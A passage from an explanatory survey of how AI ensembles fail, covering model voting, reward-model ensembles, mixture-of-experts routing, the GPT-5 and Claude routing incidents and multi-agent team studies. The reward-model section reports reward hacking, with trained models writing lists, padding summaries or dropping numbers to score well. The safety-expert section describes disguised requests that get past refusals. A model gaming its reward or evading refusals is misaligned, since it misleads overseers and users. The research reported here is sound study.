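| Classifying speakers at council meetings | 3 versions of one model | 86.7% | 87.7% |

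The rows on sentences and explanations come from Kohli. The legal row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15 models. The five-model team, from Fortuna and Bertalanič, beat its average member by 22 points but never beat its strongest. In the last row, from *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), all three versions were between 84.7% and 86.7% accurate, so the vote didn't combine a strong version with a much weaker one. The versions also received different input, which made their errors less alike.

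As with the 1986 programs, a designer who has not tested the models thoroughly cannot know which is best. In that case, it is more realistic to compare the vote with the average model, which it usually beats.

A group has another way to succeed when it estimates a quantity, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates, averaging copies of one model reduced the typical error by only about 6%. Combining five models from different developers reduced the error by 26% compared with the average member, and did better than the best of the five.

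### Reward models that share a weakness

In an ordinary vote, a shared error does damage only when an input happens to trigger it. Training a language model can make such errors much more common. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a reward model, which learns from human preferences how to score answers. The language model may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Using several reward models should help if their weaknesses differ.

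Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with groups of five reward models. In one kind of group, the models shared their pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and differed only in the random choices of the later training on preferences. In the other kind, each model had its own pretraining run. The researchers used the groups to pick the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one produced without this selection. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group that shared its pretraining and 90% with a group that did not.

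Reward hacking continued when Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against these groups of reward models. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since a summary that states little contains few errors. Every reward model in the group rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers but make the same mistakes on answers far from anything in their training data, and that training pushes the language model toward such answers.

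Later work has clarified why adding reward models has limited effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors average out to zero, training against a group of n models approaches the ideal result as n grows, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the group keeps it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, add that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge scores an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the judges were right.

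They also calculate that when a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the expected overestimate of the winner's quality is at most about √(2V ln K), where V is the variance of the panel's average error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited panel only halves V compared with a single judge, which lowers this limit by 29%. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 1,024 cancels that improvement.

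Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. The five reward models together chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single one did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers was very weak, and only 41% of the problems had any right answer among the candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the reward rose more smoothly in training against several evaluators than against one, but that with longer training it kept rising while accuracy fell.

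Researchers have also made cheaper versions of such groups. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that give one shared network several scoring outputs, and others that merge several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results with separate pretraining, so sharing most of a network may save money but reduce the diversity that makes a group useful.

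### Weighted votes and different thresholds

Giving more accurate voters more weight can improve a majority vote. For two options and independent errors, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weight for each voter as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that equal weights are best when all the voters are equally accurate.

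Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds. In the hazard trial, Gemini's odds of being right were 62 to 7 and Qwen's were 40 to 30, which multiply to about 11.8 to 1. Under this rule, the two should outvote GPT-5-mini only if its odds are worse than that, which means it fails more than 7.8% of the time, the same break-even point as before. If GPT-5-mini is more reliable, the best weighted vote always matches its answer.

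Weighting the votes does less to correct shared errors. On Kohli's main test, weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key lowered it to 70.7%. Across four tests, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters.

Changing the number of votes needed for a decision can help more when one kind of error is worse than the other. For hazard codes, an omitted warning may be worse than an unnecessary one, which is a reason to keep a code that only one model reports. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied the choice of voting threshold with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, programs and answers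 to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai set the thresholds using half of the items and tested them on the other half.

The loss measure gave false approvals and false rejections different weights. Choosing the threshold to suit those weights, while assuming independent errors, cut the loss by about 13% compared with a majority vote. Accounting for correlations as well brought the total reduction to 15.7%. Most of the reduction therefore came from adjusting the threshold to the weights, which a designer can do without measuring correlations.

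But no threshold removes the shared errors. Li and Hai treat each vote as depending on a hidden score, part of which all the models share. The scores of open-weight models from different families were correlated at about 0.6. At that level, if each model is right 80% of the time, even a majority vote among an unlimited number of models is wrong about 14% of the time.

### Comparing evidence and asking a person

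A system can also examine the reasoning behind the answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares the agents' reasoning step by step and finds the points where it diverges. Another model then compares the next few steps on each side and chooses the side with better support. The researchers trained this model on examples that discourage it from simply following the majority.

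Comparing evidence beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average across four tests. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% of the time on harder competition problems. When the majority was right, it chose a wrong answer 2.7% of the time on the school problems and 8.3% of the time on the competition problems. At these rates, comparing evidence is more accurate than majority voting only if the majority is wrong in at least 4% of the school problems that some agent gets right, or about 9% of such competition problems.

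Yang and colleagues used small models, and the method's advantage on school mathematics fell from 3.3–4.1 points with the weakest to 0.4–0.7 points with the strongest. The method can't help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. An ordinary model acting as judge did about as well as a majority vote overall, and on school mathematics it chose the right answer in only 7% of the cases in which a minority was right.

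Referring doubtful cases to a person can correct errors that all the models share, if the system selects the right cases. One way to select them is by the margin of the vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. When errors are independent, only the size of the lead matters, as in MAKER's votes on puzzle moves, so an 8–6 vote is no more reliable than a 2–0 vote.

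Shared errors make unanimous votes less trustworthy. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), researchers checked whether three models' grades for about 1,000 short answers fell on the correct side of a threshold. The models disagreed on 155 answers, and all three were wrong on another 89. Their combined score was wrong on 156 answers, including those 89. Sending every disagreement to a perfect human grader would therefore have corrected 67 errors and left 89.

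In Kohli's main test, by contrast, only about a tenth of the panel's errors came from unanimous votes. Unanimous votes were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had erred independently. Votes with any disagreement were wrong 37% of the time, so checking those first would have found more errors per check, but reviewing them all would have meant checking 68% of the items.

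In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate when to check unanimous votes first. In their model, nine agents normally err 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share misleading evidence and err far more often. A checker (a person or another model) errs 2% of the time. The table gives the overall error rate when the checker reviews about a quarter of the cases.

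| Agents' error rate with misleading evidence | No checks | Random checks | Close votes first | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 9.4% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

At 90%, checking close votes first is worse than checking at random, and checking unanimous votes first is best. A designer cannot tell from the votes alone which row applies, but could estimate the missing error rates by reviewing a random sample of cases at every vote margin, including unanimous ones.

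Another way to choose cases for human review is to use the model's own confidence, which requires no vote. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), one model got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the four-fifths of its answers with the highest confidence. Having a person correct the errors in the remaining fifth would have removed about 70% of all errors.

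The person reviewing these cases also makes mistakes, and the way the system presents a case can add to them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) recommends referring a case to a person when the system's confidence is below the accuracy expected of that person. It cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. The explanations did not improve the joint accuracy of person and AI any more than a plain confidence score did.

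## Mixture-of-experts models and the router that picks the part

A voting system runs every part on every input and then chooses among the answers, whereas a router chooses a part before any of them run, using only the input. Routing takes less computation because the other parts don't run, but it leaves the system with no second answer to compare. Some companies put a router in front of several complete models. Many large language models also have routers inside them, which select small pieces of the network for each token. The risk is simpler to calculate when the router chooses among complete models.

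### When one part handles each input

If exactly one part handles each input, the system fails whenever that part fails. Let wᵢ be the share of inputs that the router sends to part i, and fᵢ the fraction of those inputs on which part i fails. Part i then causes failures on a share wᵢ × fᵢ of all inputs. No input counts twice, so the shares add up:

system failure = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The overall failure rate is an average of the parts' failure rates, weighted by how often the router chooses each part. Adding parts does not in itself raise or lower it. This holds whether or not the parts fail independently, because it doesn't matter whether the idle parts would have failed too.

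The system's failure rate depends on how often the router picks the wrong expert. Suppose two experts each fail on 1% of inputs in their own subject and 20% in the other's. If the router picks the wrong expert for 3% of inputs, the system fails on 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 20% = 1.57% of inputs.

| Router picks the wrong expert | System fails |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% |
| 3% of the time | 1.6% |
| 10% of the time | 2.9% |
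| 50% of the time (a coin toss) | 10.5% |

A single general model that fails on 2% of all inputs would fail less often than this pair if the router were wrong more than 5.3% of the time, since (2 − 1)/(20 − 1) = 0.053. Splitting one model into specialists therefore reduces failures only if the router is accurate enough, given the gap between the specialists' failure rates on their strong and weak subjects.

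A wrong choice by the router does less harm than a failure of a voting rule, because in this example the wrong expert still gets 80% of misrouted inputs right. But the example assumes that misrouted inputs are no harder than others. A question that is hard to assign to a subject may also be hard to answer. If the experts failed on 40% of misrouted inputs, the system would fail 2.2% of the time.

With any router, the system fails on an input if every expert would fail on it, and succeeds if every expert would succeed. Its failure rate is therefore at least that of a backup set built from the same experts and at most that of a chain. If the two experts' failures are independent on each input, these limits are 0.2% and 20.8%. To reach the lower limit, the router would have to predict which expert was about to make a mistake, not just recognize the subject.

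### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens, then uses a feed-forward network to transform each token's numbers separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that single feed-forward network with several, called experts.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set out the usual procedure. The router multiplies the token's numbers by a table of learned values, which gives one score for each expert. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Only the k experts with the highest weights run. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by its weight and adds the results:

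layer output = sum of pₑ × Eₑ(x) over the k selected experts

Here x is the token's list of numbers, Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and pₑ is its weight. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. A layer that selects two experts adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's, and does not run the other two. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to one.

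The layer adds this sum to the token's numbers and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each and selects eight experts per layer, so every token goes through 128 expert calculations. The next token may go to different experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts out of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion possible groups per layer.

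An expert in such a layer is one part of the network and cannot process a question or produce an answer without the rest. Nobody assigns it a subject. Training adjusts the experts, the routers and the attention steps together, and often includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others.

The averaging formula therefore doesn't apply inside these layers. Each expert produces numbers that the layer adds together, not an answer that is right or wrong, so it has no failure rate to put into the formula. Two experts' errors can cancel or reinforce each other in the sum, and later layers can correct the result or make it worse. The formula fits better with the classical designs that *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes, in which each expert is a local model for one region of the possible inputs, if the router picks a single expert.

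### What the experts specialize in

Researchers disagree about how far experts divide the work by subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts have narrow tasks rather than subjects. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, write one-sentence descriptions of hundreds of experts from three mixture-of-experts models. It based each description on the 20 passages in which that expert had changed a token's numbers most. A separate run used the description to judge which of 20 other passages belonged to the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

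One expert in OLMoE mainly closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical names. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences to suit 30 of the OLMoE experts. The matching expert was usually among those that most promoted the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select that expert at all in 80% of cases.

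These descriptions come from the passages in which an expert had its greatest effect, so they may reveal little about what it usually does. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) instead looked for recognizable features in a layer's output and traced each one to the experts that contributed most to it. It also reports fine-grained specialization in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with features as narrow as the names of sailing knots.

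Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined the routers' weights and reached a very different conclusion. They sorted the questions of a general knowledge test into nine subject areas, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law, and recorded which experts had the highest average weight in each. In all three models they tested, two to five experts per layer ranked near the top in nearly every subject. They call this group a "standing committee". The table shows the committees in one middle layer of each model.

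| Model | Experts in the layer | Experts on the committee | Committee's share of routing weight | Share if all experts had equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 2 | 29.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 3 | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 5 | 67.0% | 3.9% |

The highest share among the listed layers was 70.5%, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model also has two shared experts that run for every token, which its designers added so that the others could specialize.

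Wang and colleagues found that in every layer of OLMoE, different subjects shared on average at least 80% of their top experts. Their method may exaggerate this overlap, because they mostly recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions about law and biology may end in much the same way. *MoEXViz* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing routing, reports that six of the eight most active experts in OLMoE's final layer differed between biomedical and legal prompts, but this is weak evidence too because it used only five prompts per subject.

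Both views can be partly right. A few general experts may do most of the processing while many others have narrow tasks, and Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that experts outside the committee handle specialized vocabulary. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that each expert mixes neurons (its computing units) for different subjects. Even so, the neurons for each subject made up a larger share than usual of some experts.

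The risk of failure depends more on how widely experts are shared than on their labels. A fault in an expert that only closes brackets would impair a narrow skill, while a fault in a committee would be a common cause of failure across all subjects. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and dividing its weight among the remaining experts. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. The model also gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, compared with 3% before. They did not switch off other experts for comparison, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the layer, whichever experts it loses.

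### Whether safe behavior sits in a few experts

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. If a few experts produced the refusals, developers could concentrate their training on those experts, but a fault in them could also make the model unsafe. Some studies have found "safety experts", which the router selects much more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, train such experts directly. They compare harmful requests that a model refuses with disguised versions of them that it answers. If the router selects an expert noticeably more often for the disguised versions, they treat that expert as critical to safety. They first train only these experts to refuse, without changing the router, and then adjust the router so that disguising a request has less effect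 on which experts the router selects. In tests on three models, this blocked nearly all single-message attacks, and the models kept their general abilities.

Liang and colleagues justify this method by arguing that ordinary safety training can hide a problem without fixing it. Ordinary training adjusts the whole model at once, and it can reduce harmful answers by steering dangerous requests toward experts that already behave well. When they restored the original routing after ordinary training, its safety gains collapsed. By loose analogy with the averaging formula, the training had lowered the unsafe experts' weights but not their failure rates, so an unfamiliar request that changes the weights can bring the risk back.

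Marbut and colleagues question how concentrated safe behavior is. In GPT-OSS-20B, a few experts stand out if one counts only the highest-ranked expert for each token. Most of this apparent concentration disappears when one counts all four experts, out of 32, whose outputs each layer blends. The first of the four has only 1.1 times the weight of the last, and together they hold about 15% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% if the router treated all the experts equally.

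Marbut and colleagues also tested whether the experts that stood out in the routing influenced refusals, using steering, which means changing a model's internal activity and observing how its behavior changes. Steering these experts worked better than steering randomly chosen ones in GPT-OSS-20B, but not in OLMoE or Mixtral. Some of the tendency to refuse also seemed to bypass the experts, particularly when the model had written safety instructions. They suggest that routing may pick out experts that help recognize a harmful request, while other parts of the network produce the refusal.

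This does not directly refute Liang and colleagues, who counted every selected expert and looked for those linked to successful attacks, not to harmful requests in general. Training a few experts may also effectively change a model's behavior even if that behavior depends on much of the network. But the results make it unwise to inspect a few experts and treat the rest of the model as irrelevant to safety. Nobody designed these experts to contain one behavior, unlike the parts that developers train so that they can later remove a capability.

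### Routers between complete models

When each part is a complete model that answers on its own, the averaging formula applies again. A fault in the router can then lower quality even when every model works as before. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 as a system of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model took the harder ones, and a router chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on evidence such as how often users switched models and whether answers were correct.

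GPT-5's router broke on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He did not say in the post how many requests the fault affected.

An invented example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a fifth of all questions are hard, the fast model fails on 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and the reasoning model fails on 10% of hard ones. With a perfect router, the system fails 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% of the time. If the router breaks and sends every question to the fast model, the rate rises to 7.6%. If it sends only one hard question in ten to the fast model, the rate is 4.0%. Sending an easy question to the reasoning model wastes time and money but probably does little harm to accuracy, so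 a designer who cares most about accuracy would send doubtful questions there.

Users had trouble diagnosing the problem because many thought GPT-5 was a single model, as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman promised to adjust when the router switched models, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to request the reasoning model manually. The last two changes help users notice and correct the router's wrong choices. OpenAI had also said at launch that it planned to combine both models' abilities in a single model.

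A routing fault at Anthropic began two days before that launch and lasted much longer. The company's router chose between groups of servers that ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with different settings. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that from August 5 the router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic fixed the router on September 4 and finished deploying the fix on all platforms by September 18.

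About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The damage was uneven because the routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Suppose that 1,000 users send 50 messages each and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, or 400 messages. If the router chooses a server separately for each message, about 330 users will have at least one misrouted message, and most of those will have only one or two. If each user always stays on the same server, eight users will have all 50 of their messages misrouted and find the service consistently bad, while the other 992 will notice nothing.

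Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the fault. The tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Two unrelated bugs appeared in late August, with different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the change in load balancing.

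A fault on 0.8% of requests is also hard to find with an ordinary test. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of test questions right and misrouting lowers this to 60%. The overall score then falls by only 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, and the test would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. At the peak rate of 16%, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which a test of 1,000 questions could probably detect. But a test that goes straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing fault, however many questions it has. Anthropic has promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

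Testing can also miss faults in other software around a model. InfoQ (2026) reported that three product changes made Claude Code worse in 2026, although the underlying models were unchanged. One of them, on April 16, added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or less and the text between actions to 25 words or less. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop for two versions of Claude, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

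## Teams of agents compared with a single agent in 260 configurations

Agents in a team can divide a task, pass results back and forth and check each other's work, but each message between them takes time and can go wrong. Santos's trial on value-added tax was too small to show whether teams do better than one agent. Researchers at Google and MIT ran a much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They later added two benchmarks, which raised the number of configurations from 180 to 260. Kim, Gu and colleagues published a journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, in 2026.

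### Five arrangements

All the arrangements used the same tools and instructions, and the researchers aimed to give each team the same total amount of reasoning text as a single agent. The arrangements differed in which agents exchanged messages and how their work became the final answer.

| Arrangement (the paper's name) | Messages | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | Only what the agent does itself |
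| Unconnected team ("independent") | None between the three agents | None; the system joins their outputs together |
| Supervised team ("centralized") | Between a supervisor and three workers, for up to five rounds | The supervisor reviews the workers' outputs before combining them |
| Debating team ("decentralized") | Among all three agents, for three rounds | The agents challenge each other and look for a consensus |
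| Mixed team ("hybrid") | As in a supervised team, plus some messages between workers | The supervisor reviews, and workers can compare notes |

In the paper, "independent" means only that the agents don't communicate. Their failures can still be correlated, especially since all three usually run the same model. Joining their outputs also differs from taking a majority vote, because two correct agents can't overrule a wrong one.

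### Financial analysis and crafting plans

Kim and colleagues mostly report how much each team raised or lowered the success rate. The table converts their averages into failure rates for the first four benchmarks. The number in brackets is the error ratio, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. A ratio below one means the team failed less often.

| Task | Single agent | Unconnected team | Supervised team | Debating team |
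|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% (0.69) | 37% (0.57) | 39% (0.60) |
| Web research | 68% | 79% (1.16) | 68% (1.00) | 65% (0.96) |
| Office tasks | 37% | 44% (1.19) | 38% (1.02) | 34% (0.91) |
| Crafting plans | 43% | 83% (1.92) | 72% (1.66) | 67% (1.55) |

Mixed teams had an error ratio of 0.61 on financial analysis and 1.51 on crafting plans.

Financial questions suit a team because agents can research different aspects separately. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes the execution traces (the records of what each agent wrote and did). In them, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations. The supervisor then compared their findings. Checking works well here because wrong numbers are relatively easy to spot. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of checking made 23%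 fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31% fewer on financial analysis.

The traces also contain fewer omissions, in which an agent forgets something it had already established. The omission rate was 16% to 25% with a single agent and 8% with a supervised team. But checking explains only part of the gain on financial analysis. Unconnected teams, which had no checking, lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, and supervised teams lowered it by another eight.

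In the crafting benchmark, an agent has to make an item in the video game Minecraft. Each step uses up materials and changes what the next step can use, so agents can do little in parallel. A team has to keep telling its members what has changed, and under a fixed token budget these messages leave fewer tokens for planning. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a supervised team took 27.7. With the stated budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 170.

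Unconnected teams succeeded 17% of the time on crafting plans, close to the 18% that the chain formula predicts for three agents that each succeed 56.8% of the time. The match is probably a coincidence, since the same formula predicts 4% on financial analysis, where unconnected teams succeeded about 55% of the time. A supervisor can reject bad work but can't restore the budget that workers used on messages, and supervision recovered only 11 of the 40 percentage points that unconnected teams lost on crafting plans.

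More communication also created new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at rates of 1.8% in supervised teams, 3.2% in debating teams and 12.4% in mixed teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

The budgets may not have been equal in every respect. Supervised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often overall, but by the paper's measure the single agents had about three times as many successes per token. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, which would have favored them in the comparison.

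Using a weaker model for some agents made supervised teams worse. On web research, a supervised team made up entirely of GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time. With the smaller GPT-5-nano as supervisor, the rate fell to 21%, and with GPT-5-nano as the workers it fell to 19%. The Claude and Gemini teams also did better with the strong model as workers than as supervisor. A designer who can use a strong model for only some agents should therefore probably use it for the workers, although each comparison uses a single benchmark of 100 tasks.

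### The 17-fold error figure

Kim and colleagues report that unconnected agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and that a supervisor limits this to 4.4-fold. Other papers often repeat these numbers, but they cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent already failed on 53% of tasks on average, and no team can fail on more than 100%, so the highest possible ratio is about 1.9. Even on office tasks, where single agents failed least, the highest possible ratio is 2.7.

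The confusion began with the study's first version, which defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's and reported values of 17.2 and 4.4. The enlarged version separates two measures. The task-level ratio, which compares how often teams and single agents fail, is about 1.1 to 1.3. The values 17.2 and 4.4 are for a trace-level measure, which uses the text of execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

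The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret, even as a measure of extra work. The researchers counted no coordination failures in unconnected teams, since those agents exchange no messages. They also used one fixed value per arrangement for all six benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how the problem varies between tasks. In the first version of the study, a higher trace-level value seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools, but that effect is no longer statistically significant in the enlarged version.

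Later papers have repeated the mistake. Banu still defines the two figures as ratios of failure rates and presents them as consistent with a theorem about unchecked agents, though with a warning not to put them into the theorem's formulas. But the theorem rules out a ratio of 17.2, because it limits the amplification to the number of agents, and the unconnected teams had three. The same limit applies to any chain of equally reliable parts.

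He and Yu (2026) write in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* that uncoordinated systems can "amplify errors by up to 17×" and credit the finding to a different study, a catalogue of the ways agent teams fail. Taken literally, the figure would raise a 2% failure rate to 34% in an unconnected team. The task-level ratio would raise it to between 2.2% and 2.6%, although that ratio too comes from agents that failed much more often than 2% of the time.

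### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula with 20 parameters that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and how often a single agent succeeds. On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explained 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). In the first version of the paper, which used four benchmarks, the figure was 51%.

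The formula identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. It can rank the arrangements correctly even when its predicted success rates are wrong. But the held-out cases came from benchmarks that the researchers had also used to fit the formula. When they left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates on it poorly.

They also tested the formula on the web research benchmark with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it predicted that mixed teams would do best, with 56% success. Mixed teams actually achieved 39% to 44%, and a supervised or debating team did better each time.

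The study's best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but six benchmarks are too few to separate this effect from that of how easily agents can divide each task. Such a limit is plausible because a better agent leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, while the team still has to coordinate. The rule also fits the first four benchmarks fairly well. Teams gained most on financial analysis, where single agents succeeded 35% of the time, and lost on crafting plans, where they succeeded 57% of the time, though these tasks also differ in how easily agents can divide them.

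Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistics support it less strongly than that. The term that passes their strictest test is the single agent's success rate, which only shows that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. The threshold comes from another term, which measures whether adding agents helps less as that success rate rises, and which does not pass the same test (p = 0.105).

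Results on the two added benchmarks, which test software repair and command-line work, match the 45% rule in 94% of combinations of model and benchmark. However, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark, so a typical success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. On software repair, GPT-5 succeeded 65% of the time alone and 60% with a supervisor, a difference of one task.

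Chance can also make weak agents appear to benefit from teamwork. Suppose a single agent and four kinds of team all have a true success rate of 45%. On 20 tasks, the single agent will score 35% or less about a quarter of the time, while the best of the four teams will score about 56% on average. The losses above the threshold are better evidence, because even the best team did worse than the single agent. On software repair, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 70% of the time alone and 55% in its best team.

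### Teams of newer models

The main study used models from 2025, and the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably succeed at many of its tasks alone. If the 45% rule holds, teams would have less to gain on those tasks. But designers can also give newer models harder work, on which a single agent still often fails. On web research, single agents using the three newer models failed 55% to 66% of the time. The best team lowered the failure rate from 55% to 52% with GPT-5.2, and by 14 percentage points with each of the Gemini models.

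In customer service, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that stronger models lost the most from working in teams. On airline tasks, the weakest of four small models, GPT-5-nano, passed 64 runs alone and 68 as a team. The strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 121 alone and 83 as a team, and the other two also passed fewer runs as teams. Across the whole study, teams more often used up their allowance or failed to act, but failed in other ways less often. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research in which two coding models working together also did worse than one alone.

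Results for the largest models are less negative. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents and teams on building software applications, using OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests comparing a team with a single agent that reasons for longer.

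Teams have done better when many agents could search at once and one agent's discovery helped the others. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared notes in a common folder while they solved unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved as many puzzles as four times as many agents working separately. Four communicating agents also produced a smaller program for recognizing handwritten digits than any known human solution. Park and colleagues add that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or when the agents can't measure their progress.

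A fair comparison of coordinated and separate agents has to give both groups the same area to search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A Chinese summary, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), reports that coordinated agents found 266 flaws and separate agents found 21. The coordinated group used about four times as many tokens and searched far more of the code, but within the same core folders, the two groups needed about the same number of tokens per flaw. They mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common, so a company that wants to miss as few as possible has reason to use both.

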